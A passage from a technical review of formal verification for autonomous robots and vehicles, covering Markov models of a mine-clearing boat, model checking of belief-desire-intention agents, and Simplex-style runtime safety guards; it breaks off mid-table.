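In March, Izzo and colleagues argued that a Markov chain always suffices. Their first theorem assumes that all sensor events and all reports on the outcomes of actions have independent probability distributions. The second allows the physical environment and the human operators to be modelled as Markov chains, possibly linked by conditional probabilities. In the talk three months earlier, Veres and colleagues had stated this second theorem with Markov decision processes instead of chains. Izzo and colleagues present the change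 as a sign of how much the simplified language helps.

The outline proof treats the set of current beliefs as the state. In each cycle, rules and plans change some beliefs in a fixed way, and sensor events and action reports change others with known probabilities. The current state therefore determines the probability of each possible next state, as a Markov chain requires.

The proof has no step for choosing between plans when one event triggers two of them. The same paper keeps a plan selection function but acknowledges that a more complex one might not fit a Markov chain. In its sample code for the survey boat, a random event with probability 0.5 determines which area the boat surveys first.

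Modelling a decision as a random choice gives a Markov chain, but averaging over the options can hide a bad one. Suppose the boat completes its mission with probability 0.9 if it starts in area A and 0.5 if it starts in area B. If the chain gives each area a probability of 0.5, the calculated probability of success is 0.7. If the real selection function always picks area B, the true probability is 0.5. With a Markov decision process, the calculation gives a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9, and these bounds hold for any selection function.

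In November, Izzo and colleagues repaired this with two new theorems. Both assume known probability distributions for sensor events and action reports.

- If every plan has a different triggering condition, a Markov chain can model the agent's reasoning.
- Whether or not the conditions differ, a Markov decision process can model it.

They also enlarged the state to

s[t] = {B[t], E[t], λ[t]}

where B[t] is the set of current beliefs at cycle t, E[t] the current events and λ[t] the position in every plan. The March proof had relied on some belief marking each action in progress. Without such a mark, two situations with the same beliefs could lead to different actions, and the beliefs alone would not determine the probabilities of what comes next. Since there are finitely many beliefs, events and plan positions, the number of states is finite.

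The argument for the first theorem is that if all the triggering conditions differ, each event triggers at most one plan, so the plan selection function never has more than one plan to select from. If two plans share a triggering condition, the available plans become the choices in a Markov decision process.

Even this version needs a stronger condition than it states. In LISA a triggering condition includes both the event and the context, so two conditions can be different and still be true together. In the boat program in Izzo's thesis, for example, finishing a block triggers one plan if the boat missed some spots and the sea is calm, and another if the boat is already re-exploring. All of this can be true at once, so a single event can trigger both plans. A safe version of the theorem would require that no two plans with the same triggering event can have true contexts at the same time.

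The state also needs counters, because s[t] does not record how long the boat has been waiting. The chance of a reply depends on that time, as the table of delays shows. The generated PRISM code includes counters, which fixes the problem in practice but adds states.

### The mine-clearing boat

The November paper's case study is the mine-hunting boat, which surveys an area of sea in parallel lanes and marks possible mines for human operators to assess. If the sea becomes too rough, the boat stops and waits for instructions.

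The program has 10 plans, 3 logic rules, 4 percepts (beliefs that come from sensors) and 4 actions, which have 5 possible reports in total. Two plans share a triggering condition in the decision-process version, so the program doesn't specify when the boat goes back for missed spots, whereas every plan in the chain version has a different triggering condition. Izzo and colleagues ran the query about finishing within 100 steps on both versions, using PRISM on a laptop.

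| | Markov decision process | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| States | 270,268 | 157,072 |
| Transitions | 420,431 | 231,148 |
| Time to build the model (seconds) | 38.061 | 38.146 |
| Time to check the query (seconds) | 1.901 | 2.052 |
| Memory (MB) | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Minimum probability of finishing within 100 steps | 0.6357 | 0.6389 |

Making every trigger different removed 42 percent of the states and cut memory use by about two thirds, but saved no time. The smaller model took 0.15 seconds longer to check, although Izzo writes the opposite, that checking time was consistent with the larger number of states in the decision process. The difference may mean nothing, because the times are averages over several runs and Izzo does not give their spread. Izzo suggests that the building times are nearly equal because PRISM stores models as decision diagrams.

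Izzo points out that with different triggers, the programmer may need extra beliefs, longer plans or more rules to get the same behaviour, and any of these can enlarge the model again.

Both models are far smaller than they could have been. The ten plans in the thesis's listing have 64,800 combinations of positions, and the 12 beliefs that are not action reports have 4,096 combinations of values, which makes about 265 million combinations in all. The decision process reaches only about a thousandth as many states. Some of this reduction may come from plans moving in step, but much of it probably comes from ordinary program logic that would shrink a Jason model too, such as contexts that keep plans from running together.

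In the thesis, Izzo asked PRISM further questions about the same boat:

| Question | Decision process (maximum) | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Do "continue" and "abort" ever arrive together? | 0 | 0 |
| Does the boat complete the mission without an error? | 0.4470 | 0.4416 |
| Does an error occur within 100 steps? | 0.6723 | 0.6713 |
| Expected fuel cost by the end of the mission | 5.7671 | 5.7664 |

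The high error probability is arguably the study's most useful result. An error means that two contradictory beliefs are true together, and Izzo concludes that the program probably contains a logical fault. Three rules can set the error belief, and the first row rules out one of them. Of the other two, one applies when drive mode and park mode are on together, which parallel plans make possible. The other applies when the boat believes it has reached the last waypoint but is not at a waypoint. This second error could be a fault of the translation. In Izzo's code pattern for percepts, the belief about the last waypoint switches off one update after the boat leaves a waypoint, which may be long enough to trigger the rule.

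These answers also change the meaning of the main result. In the Markov chain, the boat completes the mission within 100 steps with probability 0.6389, but completes it without an error, in any number of steps, with probability only 0.4416. So in at least 19.7 percent of runs, the boat completes the mission within 100 steps while the error belief is set. Each reasoning cycle takes two steps of the model, so 100 steps allow only 50 cycles.

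### Choosing plans with the model at sea

Designers normally use a model before the machine goes into service. Izzo and colleagues also want the agent to carry the model and query it when choosing a plan. Building the boat's model took 38 seconds, but this is needed only once, and each later query took about two seconds.

When an event triggers several plans, the selection function sets the model to the boat's current state. It then asks PRISM for the probability of success under each plan, and picks the plan with the highest. The designer has to write the query, and a great deal depends on it. Take the simplified survey boat with two units of fuel left and a 0.1 chance of bad weather:

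| Query | Survey another block | Go home now |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting home | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability of getting home with two blocks surveyed | 0.9 | 0 |

The boat goes home under the first query. Under the second, it surveys another block, with a 10 percent chance of going adrift. Both choices follow correctly from the model, so the designer is responsible for including the danger in the query.

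The March paper also describes a shortcut. The agent gives PRISM the opposite of its goal, such as "the mission never succeeds", and PRISM returns counterexamples, most probable first. Each counterexample is a path on which the mission succeeds, and the agent takes the first action on the most probable one. However, that path may not belong to the best plan. If one plan has a single successful path with probability 0.4 and another has three with probability 0.3 each, the shortcut picks the first plan, although the second succeeds with probability 0.9.

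Another way to use the model is to leave the choice of plan to the ordinary program. Separate software runs a fixed set of queries and turns the answers into beliefs. For example, the agent might come to believe that it will probably run short of fuel, which could trigger a plan to return to base.

Two seconds per query is probably fast enough for deciding whether to go back over a block, but it is too slow for avoiding a collision, which the design leaves to separate control software. Queries on larger programs would take longer. If several events each trigger several plans, the agent needs several answers at once, and Izzo suggests postponing the decision when they take longer than one cycle.

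The agent also may not need to run PRISM at sea. A single run can compute the probability of success from every state of the model, so the designers could store the results in a table before the boat leaves. Running PRISM at sea becomes more useful when the model's probabilities change, for example because of a new weather forecast.

Checking the decision process in advance remains valuable in either case, because a minimum probability over all choices holds for any selection function, including one that runs PRISM, as long as the model and its probabilities are right. The mine-clearing boat is weak evidence for choosing plans this way, because it has only one open choice and Izzo found no obvious performance advantage in the version that included it. When Izzo finished the thesis, the method had not been tried in real-world applications, apart from preliminary tests.

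### Whether the simpler language has proved its worth

The central claim is that a LISA agent is easier to verify than a comparable Jason agent. Neither the 2016 papers nor the thesis measures this. The case study compares two LISA programs with each other, so it shows the effect of different triggers but not of dropping Jason's selection functions. To test the claim directly, one could write the same mission in both languages, give both models the same probabilities and compare the number of states. The test would also need to vary how long actions take, because delays can cancel out any reduction in states.

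The first two premises of the argument for simplification, that strong assurance needs full coverage and that coverage comes to take a lot of effort, do not depend on such a test, but the third and fourth do, at least partly. Izzo and colleagues showed that a program with 10 plans can express a plausible survey mission and that a laptop can check it in under a minute. This supports the third premise for one small task, though the program probably contained a fault.

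The fourth premise, that what engineers prove about the simple version also holds for the running machine, is more doubtful. A LISA program can be compiled into a modified version of Jason, which executes one action per cycle. Izzo maintains that the model stays valid as long as the programmer does not customise Jason's selection functions, but offers no proof. In the example with five plans, a Jason agent that takes the plans in turn passes through 16 combinations of positions in those plans, but a model in which the plans move in step contains only four of them. The check would not detect a dangerous combination among the other 12. Izzo's own simulation avoided this problem by running the reasoning cycle directly in Matlab.

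The translation has a similar weakness. According to the papers, a plan starts when a belief changes. The PRISM code in the thesis has no variables for events and only tests whether the belief is true. Suppose the sea is still rough when the boat finishes its plan for rough seas. The plan starts again in the PRISM model, but not in the agent described in the papers, because the belief has not changed. The model leaves out something the agent can do, so it is not an over-approximation, and a safety proof for the model does not automatically hold for the agent.

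Izzo says that the probabilities for the boat's actions were arbitrary. The program extract in the November paper gives 0.5 as the probability setting for the sea becoming too rough, and the thesis gives 0.1, yet both report the same mission probabilities to four decimal places, so at least one of the listings is presumably not the program that produced the results. The mission probability of about 0.64 is therefore best read as showing that the method produces an answer, rather than as an estimate for any real boat.

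The model also assumes that the sensors and motion control work. The March paper assumes that every action can assess its own outcome and report it correctly. In the boat's model, "areas left unexplored" is a belief that switches on and off with set probabilities, and no separate variable records whether the boat has actually missed anything. "Mission complete" is also a note that the boat makes to itself, so the query about the mission measures how likely the boat is to believe that it has finished. If the sonar misses a strip of seabed and the miss goes undetected, the boat can make that note while a mine is still in the water.

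Izzo tested the complete system only in simulation, with a model of the boat's motion and a three-dimensional display. The thesis contains no trial on water and no larger case study.

Later work has used LISA or built on similar ideas, but does not seem to have supplied the missing comparison. *Testing, Verification and Improvements of Timeliness in ROS processes* (2016) uses LISA with the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots, and describes LISA's structure as simpler than that of its predecessors. Researchers at Sheffield then turned to cars. Al-Nuaimi, Qu and Veres (2018) used PRISM to verify decisions in *A stochastically verifiable decision making framework for autonomous ground vehicles*, and Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues added a second model checker, MCMAS, in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Al Nuaimi explains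 in a thesis on the same project that MCMAS checks the agent's logic for consistency and stability. The car's software runs with the robot simulator Gazebo.

Timing comparisons exist for other agent languages, but they mostly compare checkers. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites experiments in which PRISM was significantly more efficient than AJPF and another checker, SPIN. It also reports a verification time of 1.3 seconds with PRISM for a Markov chain of only 98 states, and about 0.14 seconds for a chain checked with a newer tool called Storm. The programs and computers differ, so none of these times can be compared directly with LISA's two seconds for 270,268 states. They do suggest that a fair test of LISA against Jason would have to use the same checker for both, since changing the checker might affect the time more than changing the language.

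## Verifying only the part that makes decisions

LISA makes agents easier to check by restricting the language that programmers write them in. Engineers can also leave the machine as complicated as its task requires, put its high-level choices into one small agent, and verify only that agent. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for this approach in *Verifying autonomous systems*. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) develops it in detail for rescue robots, satellites and cars. That paper first circulated in 2013, so its running times come from a laptop of that period.

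### From sensor readings to beliefs

A car's radar might measure a gap of 43.7 metres, but an agent's decision to accelerate depends only on whether the gap is safe. In the design that Dennis and colleagues use, a program called the abstraction engine turns streams of numbers into beliefs that are either present or absent. It also turns the agent's decisions, such as "accelerate", into instructions for the control software.

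The agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language based on Jason, with the same kind of plans. AJPF checks the program that will control the machine, so engineers don't have to show that a separate model matches it, which they must do with LISA.

The method has four steps:

1. The engineers read the abstraction engine's code and list every belief it can pass to the agent.
2. They replace the sensors, the control software and the outside world with a short program that picks a random combination of these beliefs whenever the agent acts.
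3. AJPF treats each random pick as a fork in the run, follows every branch, and compares each run with the specification.
4. The engineers write down what they assume about the rest of the machine as logical formulas, and deduce what follows for the whole system.

One example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the sensors and motors work and that the person stays still, and used a theorem prover to deduce that the robot finds the person. The deduction fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the robot might never be in the same square as a person who moves. An assumption like that can easily go unnoticed in a hand-built model of the whole scene.

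### A driver who brakes and accelerates at once

The cruise-control agent for a single lane has one rule and seven plans. Its goal is to drive at the speed limit. It accelerates when it believes that the car is a safe distance behind the one in front and that the driver is neither braking nor accelerating. It brakes if the distance becomes unsafe. The driver can override the agent, but it still accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe.

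Four beliefs can reach this agent: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. AJPF proved the property

G (A accelerate → B safe)

where A means "the agent performs this action" and B means "the agent believes this". In words, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the distance is safe.

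In four of the 16 combinations, the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues kept these in. The 16 combinations over-approximate what drivers do, so a proof that covers all of them also covers every real driver. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether the four contradictory cases are unrealistic, because a faulty sensor could report braking and acceleration at once.

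The agent brakes in these cases because its plan for an accelerating driver applies only if the driver is not also braking. If a programmer had left out that condition, a check of "never accelerate while the driver is braking" would fail, and the engineers would have to decide whether the counterexample was a real danger or a false alarm.

Over-approximation also makes the search longer. A second version of the agent changes lanes according to the UK's Highway Code and receives seven beliefs. That makes 128 combinations, including some in which the car is in the leftmost and the rightmost lane at once. AJPF proved that this agent moves the car left or right only when it believes that side is safe.

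To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues let the incoming beliefs change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. The method therefore leaves out cases that can occur on a real road, such as the car in front braking while the agent is still reasoning.

### What the checks cost

Dennis and colleagues give running times for satellites that have to take up positions in a formation, but not for the cruise control. The properties differ from row to row, so the table shows the scale of the work rather than the effect of any single change.

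| Agent | What the check allows for | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | No thruster faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite | Faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| One satellite | Faults in any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| Leader of four satellites | One formation | 1,381 | 18 minutes 6 seconds |
| Leader of four satellites | A change of formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds |

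In these runs AJPF explored roughly one to seven states per second. PRISM took about 40 seconds in total for the 270,268 states of the mine-clearing boat. The two kinds of state are not equivalent, but the difference in speed is large enough to restrict what engineers can check. For one property, Dennis and colleagues wanted to allow for repairable faults in all three thrusters but had to limit them to one thruster. They call the technology "very slow" and treat its speed as their most urgent problem.

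The checks found faults that testing had missed. The satellite software had already run in simulation and on a physical test rig when AJPF found cases in which information changed unusually fast, such as a thruster that broke again just after the agent had fixed it. The programmers added plans to handle these cases.

### Vehicle platoons in two tools

A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote a Gwendolen agent that handles joining and leaving. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells the vehicle behind the intended position to drop back. Once the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. Automatic speed control then closes the gap, and automatic steering takes over once the vehicle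 is close enough to the one in front.

AJPF was too slow for a whole platoon and could not represent real time. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, can represent time but not beliefs or intentions. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work:

| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent program of one vehicle | Models of a leader and three followers |
| Example of a property | The vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
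| Treatment of the rest | Models of the vehicle and its communications, without time limits | Agents reduced to their inputs and outputs |
| Running time | About 20 minutes, but 12 hours for some properties | Under 3 seconds |

Uppaal also confirmed that leaving takes between 30 and 50 seconds. The paper's durations for the steps of leaving add up to only 20 to 40 seconds, so the model presumably contains a delay the paper does not mention.

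To combine the results, call the properties about beliefs and actions φa and the properties about time φt. The argument has two parts:

- AJPF shows that each agent satisfies φa when the models around it have no time limits. Removing time limits only adds possible behaviour, so these models are over-approximations, and φa also holds when the limits apply.
- Uppaal shows that the platoon satisfies φt with the reduced agents. The original agents add no delays of their own, so putting them back does not change the timing.

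The full platoon therefore satisfies both φa and φt. This reasoning works only if no single property mixes time with belief. For example, "The manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, and the vehicle believes it has started" can be split into two parts, one for each tool, but "Within five seconds, the vehicle believes it has started" can't, because the time limit applies to the belief itself.

The second part of the argument also relies on careful manual work. AJPF generated 1,396 states from the agent's code, and repeated merging reduced them to 34. Kamali and colleagues then built the 29-location Uppaal version of the agent by hand. If that version differs from the program in its inputs or outputs, the combined result may not hold. The models also assume reliable communication, on the grounds that a platoon dissolves when communication fails.

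A more serious problem arose in the AJPF check. Trying every combination of inputs, as in the cruise-control study, would have taken too long, so Kamali and colleagues supplied only inputs that their models of the vehicle and its communications could produce. In their first vehicle model, every lane change the agent requested succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, but AJPF could not detect this because no run included one. The team found the omission in simulation and corrected both the model and the agent.

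Later studies add details that these models omit. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) includes the space that vehicles occupy. A vehicle first claims room in the next lane, then turns the claim into a reservation once it decides that the move is safe. Bernardeschi and colleagues (2026) assess platoons under uncertainty with statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from a sample of simulated runs.

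### Choices rather than outcomes

A traditional safety proof shows G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead prove statements about what the agent believes and does, such as G B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The cruise-control proof shows that the agent makes the right choices given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true or that the car avoids a collision.

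The belief that the distance is safe comes from a formula that Loos and colleagues had verified in earlier work with a theorem prover. It makes sure that the following car can stop in time even if it accelerates as hard as possible until it reacts. One way to write the condition is

gap > εv + aε²/2 + (v + aε)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the following car, u the speed of the car in front and ε the longest reaction time. The strongest acceleration is a, the weakest braking that the following car can rely on is b, and the hardest braking of the car in front is c. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, ε is one second, and a, b and c are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then exceed about 60 metres. If a programmer forgot the first term, the software would accept a gap of just over 30 metres. The proof about the agent would still be valid, because the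 agent would accelerate only when it believed the distance was safe.

*Verifying autonomous systems* gives several reasons for this target. Nobody can model the real world precisely, so the outcome of an action is never certain. People also judge each other in a similar way, regarding someone as acting safely if they considered all the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Proofs about choices also distinguish a robot that knowingly chooses danger from one that makes an honest mistake. Finally, safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can check this for a software agent.

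The comparison with people also supports an objection. Most people would blame a driver who pulled out without looking, even if the driver sincerely believed that the road was clear. Similarly, a proof that an agent never knowingly chooses danger does not show whether it took enough care in forming its beliefs, and an agent that never receives a warning can easily pass verification. Engineers can partly answer this objection by specifying care as well, for example by requiring the agent to slow down when a sensor stops reporting, but they still need evidence that the sensors report correctly.

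Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that the accuracy of an agent's beliefs needs a separate analysis. In their satellite example, engineers have to establish from the sensors that the satellite recognises when it has left its path. They can prove that the agent intends to return once it believes it is off the path.

A proof about an agent's choices is also only as good as the rule the agent follows. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a taxi agent in Gwendolen for a simple grid with fixed obstacles. They used AJPF to verify that when a crash is unavoidable, the agent picks an obstacle that would cause low damage to the taxi if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage. If the software classed a pedestrian as a low-damage obstacle, the agent could satisfy this property by hitting the pedestrian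 instead of a wall.

Writing rules as formulas can at least expose problems in the rules. Fisher and colleagues translated parts of Britain's Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft. Under one formula, if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it must believe its own direction is to the right. Under another, if the agent believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome and has no instructions to the contrary, it must not believe its direction is to the right. If another aircraft approaches head-on during such a turn, the agent cannot satisfy both formulas. Both formulas also constrain only the agent's beliefs, so an aircraft with a jammed rudder could satisfy the first while flying straight ahead.

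### Controllers generated from a small model

With Gwendolen, programmers write the agent and then check it. Fraser and colleagues reverse the order for their search drone. PRISM finds the best strategy for a small Markov decision process, and they transfer it as a list of states and actions to the guidance software of a simulated quadrotor. They can also load the list back into PRISM to ask further questions about the strategy.

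This removes the need to write a decision program by hand and then prove that it makes the right choices. However, the choices are best only for the small model and the goal that PRISM optimised, such as a short mission. Even the detailed simulation simplifies the drone. It leaves out any delay between a sensor reading and its use, and it drains the battery at a constant rate, whereas a real battery's drain depends on how hard the rotors work. A drone whose battery gauge reads too high will also look up the wrong state in the list and may carry on searching when it should recharge.

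Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the decision layer is not enough if the software that perceives and acts is unreliable. They consider the whole system too complex to verify completely. The most they hope for is software built from provably correct parts, with integration tools to make the overall system satisfactory.

### Putting the parts back together

Verifying a system part by part thus depends on showing that the separate results fit together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a June 2024 workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part. It describes a rover with four components, each verified with a technique that suits it. Each component has a contract, written in logic, that states what the component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. If each assumption matches another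 component's guarantee, engineers can combine the proofs.

This is still difficult in practice. Farrell and colleagues write that how to combine the results of different techniques "remains an open question". They ask whether different techniques justify different levels of confidence, and whether engineers can be sure that the techniques are verifying the same property. They also describe a largely unsolved problem, which is how to preserve the properties of the whole system when its parts include explicit reasoning, learned models and physical processes.

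The cruise control's formula for a safe gap assumes that the car reacts within the time ε, but AJPF has no clock, and its check treats the agent's reasoning as instantaneous. Both proofs can therefore be correct even if the agent takes longer than ε to decide. To rule out such a delay, engineers would have to measure or bound the total time that the sensors, the abstraction engine and the agent take.

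Perception is harder to cover with a contract, because engineers must first define precisely what it means to see correctly. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a system that detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. An agent that then brakes sharply in traffic has chosen correctly given its beliefs, so a proof about its choices would not reveal a problem. In their roadmap, they expect languages for component contracts, and verification tools that work together, in 10 to 20 years.

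## Guarding a complex controller with a simple one

LISA and the Gwendolen agents both require engineers to verify the software that makes the machine's decisions. In another approach, engineers leave that software unverified and add a much simpler controller that only has to keep the machine safe, plus a rule for switching to it. They then prove properties of only those two parts. This is called runtime assurance, because the protection acts while the machine is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to testing and proof for machines with learned components, which engineers often cannot verify completely.

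### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) explains the reasoning behind it and questions the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it more robust.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow, simple sorting program but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. They run the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then determines whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct no matter how many bugs the fast program has.

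A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the machine will still be in a state from which the simple controller can recover. A Simplex system therefore has four elements:

- The high-performance controller does the job, and nobody has to verify it.
- The simple controller keeps the machine safe, but does the job less well or not at all.
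- The recoverable set contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on.
- The switching logic checks each command from the high-performance controller. If the command could take the machine out of the recoverable set, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the survey boat gets a complex planner that accounts for tides, forecasts and the value of each block. The simple controller can only go home, which takes one unit of fuel. The recoverable set is therefore the base, plus the survey area with at least one unit left. Since surveying a block can use two units, the switching logic must prevent another survey unless the boat has at least three. This matches the corrected rule from the model-checking example, which sends the boat home at two units.

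The guarantee follows by induction. Call the recoverable set R:

1. The machine starts in R.
2. If every state that the next command could lead to is in R, the command goes ahead and the machine stays in R.
3. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The machine is still in R at that moment, and from any state in R the simple controller keeps it there.

The machine therefore never leaves R, and R contains no unsafe states. The proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the high-performance controller, so the size of that controller doesn't affect how hard the proof is. The controller could be a neural network or a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, where the patient is the component that nobody can verify.

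Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha counts the older software as simple because it is mature and well understood. He measures a program's "residual complexity" by the number of states that engineers still have to check. A program they have fully verified and can use unchanged has a residual complexity of zero, so even a long program can count as simple.

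### What the guarantee depends on

Sha lists three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must run on time. It must also work despite all the faults the designers have agreed to consider.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, sets out further requirements as formal assumptions. The check must never pass an unsafe action. The machine must start within a certain set of states, and from every state in that set the guard must have a safe action that keeps the machine in the set. The guard must also operate only under the conditions for which its designers showed all this to be true.

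*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that, to show these conditions are met, a safety case has to analyse whatever the two controllers share, such as sensors, power, processors, memory and communication links, even if a diagram draws them as separate boxes. It must also show that the switching logic detects hazards early enough for the fallback to work.

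### A safe gap between two cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The RSS rule for following another car can serve as the switching logic of a Simplex design, although the paper does not present RSS as one.

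The rule uses the same formula as the cruise-control agent's check for a safe distance. In the worst case that it allows for, the front car brakes suddenly, and the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. With the letters explained in the table below, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + a ρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
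|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Strongest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking of the rear car after it responds | 4 m/s² |
| c | Strongest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

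During the half-second response, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 metres. The front car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or roughly two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

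The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Weakest braking of rear car (m/s²) | Strongest braking of front car (m/s²) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 4 | No limit (stops instantly) | 65.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |

Better brakes on the rear car make the biggest difference here. If engineers can show that the car always brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap shrinks by almost half.

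In a Simplex design, the planner could choose any action while the gap was at least d. If the gap fell below d, the car would have ρ seconds to respond and would then have to brake at b or harder until the gap was safe again or the car had stopped. Braking is the simple controller, and the formula gives the boundary of the recoverable set.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car following this rule never rear-ends the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the same kind for movement along the road, written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous motion.

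RSS also limits state explosion. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one, so ten nearby vehicles require ten small calculations instead of one covering all their possible combinations. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that don't conflict. If a rule also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

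### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a guard for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers often assemble such robots from ready-made packages for the Robot Operating System (ROS), many of which lack formal verification. Safe-ROS separates this navigation software from a safety system, in which each component enforces a particular safety requirement. The prototype has one such component, which requires the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

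The guard is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan. When it comes to believe an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop signal and records that the robot has stopped. A small program called the orchestrator sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes on speed commands, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to verify the property

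G (B too_close → F B stopped)

Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also modelled the orchestrator in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the orchestrator sends only zero speeds after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

The team then tried the system on an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner, in simulation and in a laboratory. In simulation, the guard stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation settings, and the guard still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

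The proofs establish less than the tests might suggest. AJPF cannot represent time, so "immediately" became "eventually". The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, so the belief shows that the agent gave the order, not that the wheels have stopped. The paper prints an extract of the checking environment, in which the random inputs include "stopped" but not "too close". If the full version also omits "too close", the property holds only because its condition never arises.

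A fixed limit of 5 centimetres also doesn't define a recoverable set, because it ignores speed. If the robot took 0.1 seconds to react and then braked at 1 m/s², it could stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds below about 0.23 m/s. A Simplex guard would use a limit that grows with speed, as the RSS gap does.

### How often guards step in

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a full Simplex design on a wheeled robot for outdoor jobs such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Its simple controller steers towards a point further along the path. The proof about this controller needs only two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Computing the recoverable set took about 100 minutes on a laptop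 for each version of the simple controller. The set depends on how sharply the path bends, so the robot selects the right part of it as it drives.

The team first simulated the equations from their proof. In each run they reversed the high-performance controller's steering for three seconds, and the guard checked where each command would take the robot in the next 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. The same check failed badly on the physical robot when the team injected faults at random on circular tracks. The table below totals the results for three curvatures and three versions of the fallback.

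| How far ahead the guard looked | Times it stepped in | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
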